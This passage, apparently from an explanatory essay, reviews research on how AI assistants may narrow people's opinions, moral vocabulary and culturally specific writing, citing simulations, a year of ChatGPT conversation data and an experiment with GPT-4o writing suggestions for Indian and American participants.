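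Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about disputed questions from an online forum. Opinions on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the American judge, had failed her own ideals by not retiring were divided at first, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds they had clustered around 0.9. Lock-in of this kind does not conserve a people's outlook, because the view that became fixed was near one end of the scale and the group's original range of opinion disappeared.

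The evidence from users is mixed. The researchers analysed a year of conversations that 167,062 people had with the models behind ChatGPT through a website. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' own messages. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. The researchers don't yet know what caused the drops. They also measured only what people typed, and someone may ask a chatbot about fewer moral subjects without holding narrower moral views.

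A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that AI can make people's writing more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. The Indians moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. A program that guessed the writer's country from the email was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them.

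Indians who wrote about Diwali, the festival of lights, without suggestions included details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their families. Essays written with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and happy gatherings, which could describe a festival almost anywhere. In a survey after the writing tasks, the Indian and American groups still differed on eight of the ten values measured, so the difference in the essays does not mean that the writers' values had changed.

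The effect on later generations could be larger. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues find that when a developer builds the same values into everyone's assistant, the values of different communities become more alike even if the communities have little contact. Children learn about their people's customs partly from what adults write, and AI models are trained on such writing too. A girl whose parents still worship Laxmi at Diwali may read mostly about sweets and gifts, and then ask an assistant trained on the same writing what the festival is for. Outsiders would be influencing her upbringing even though she still lives with her parents.
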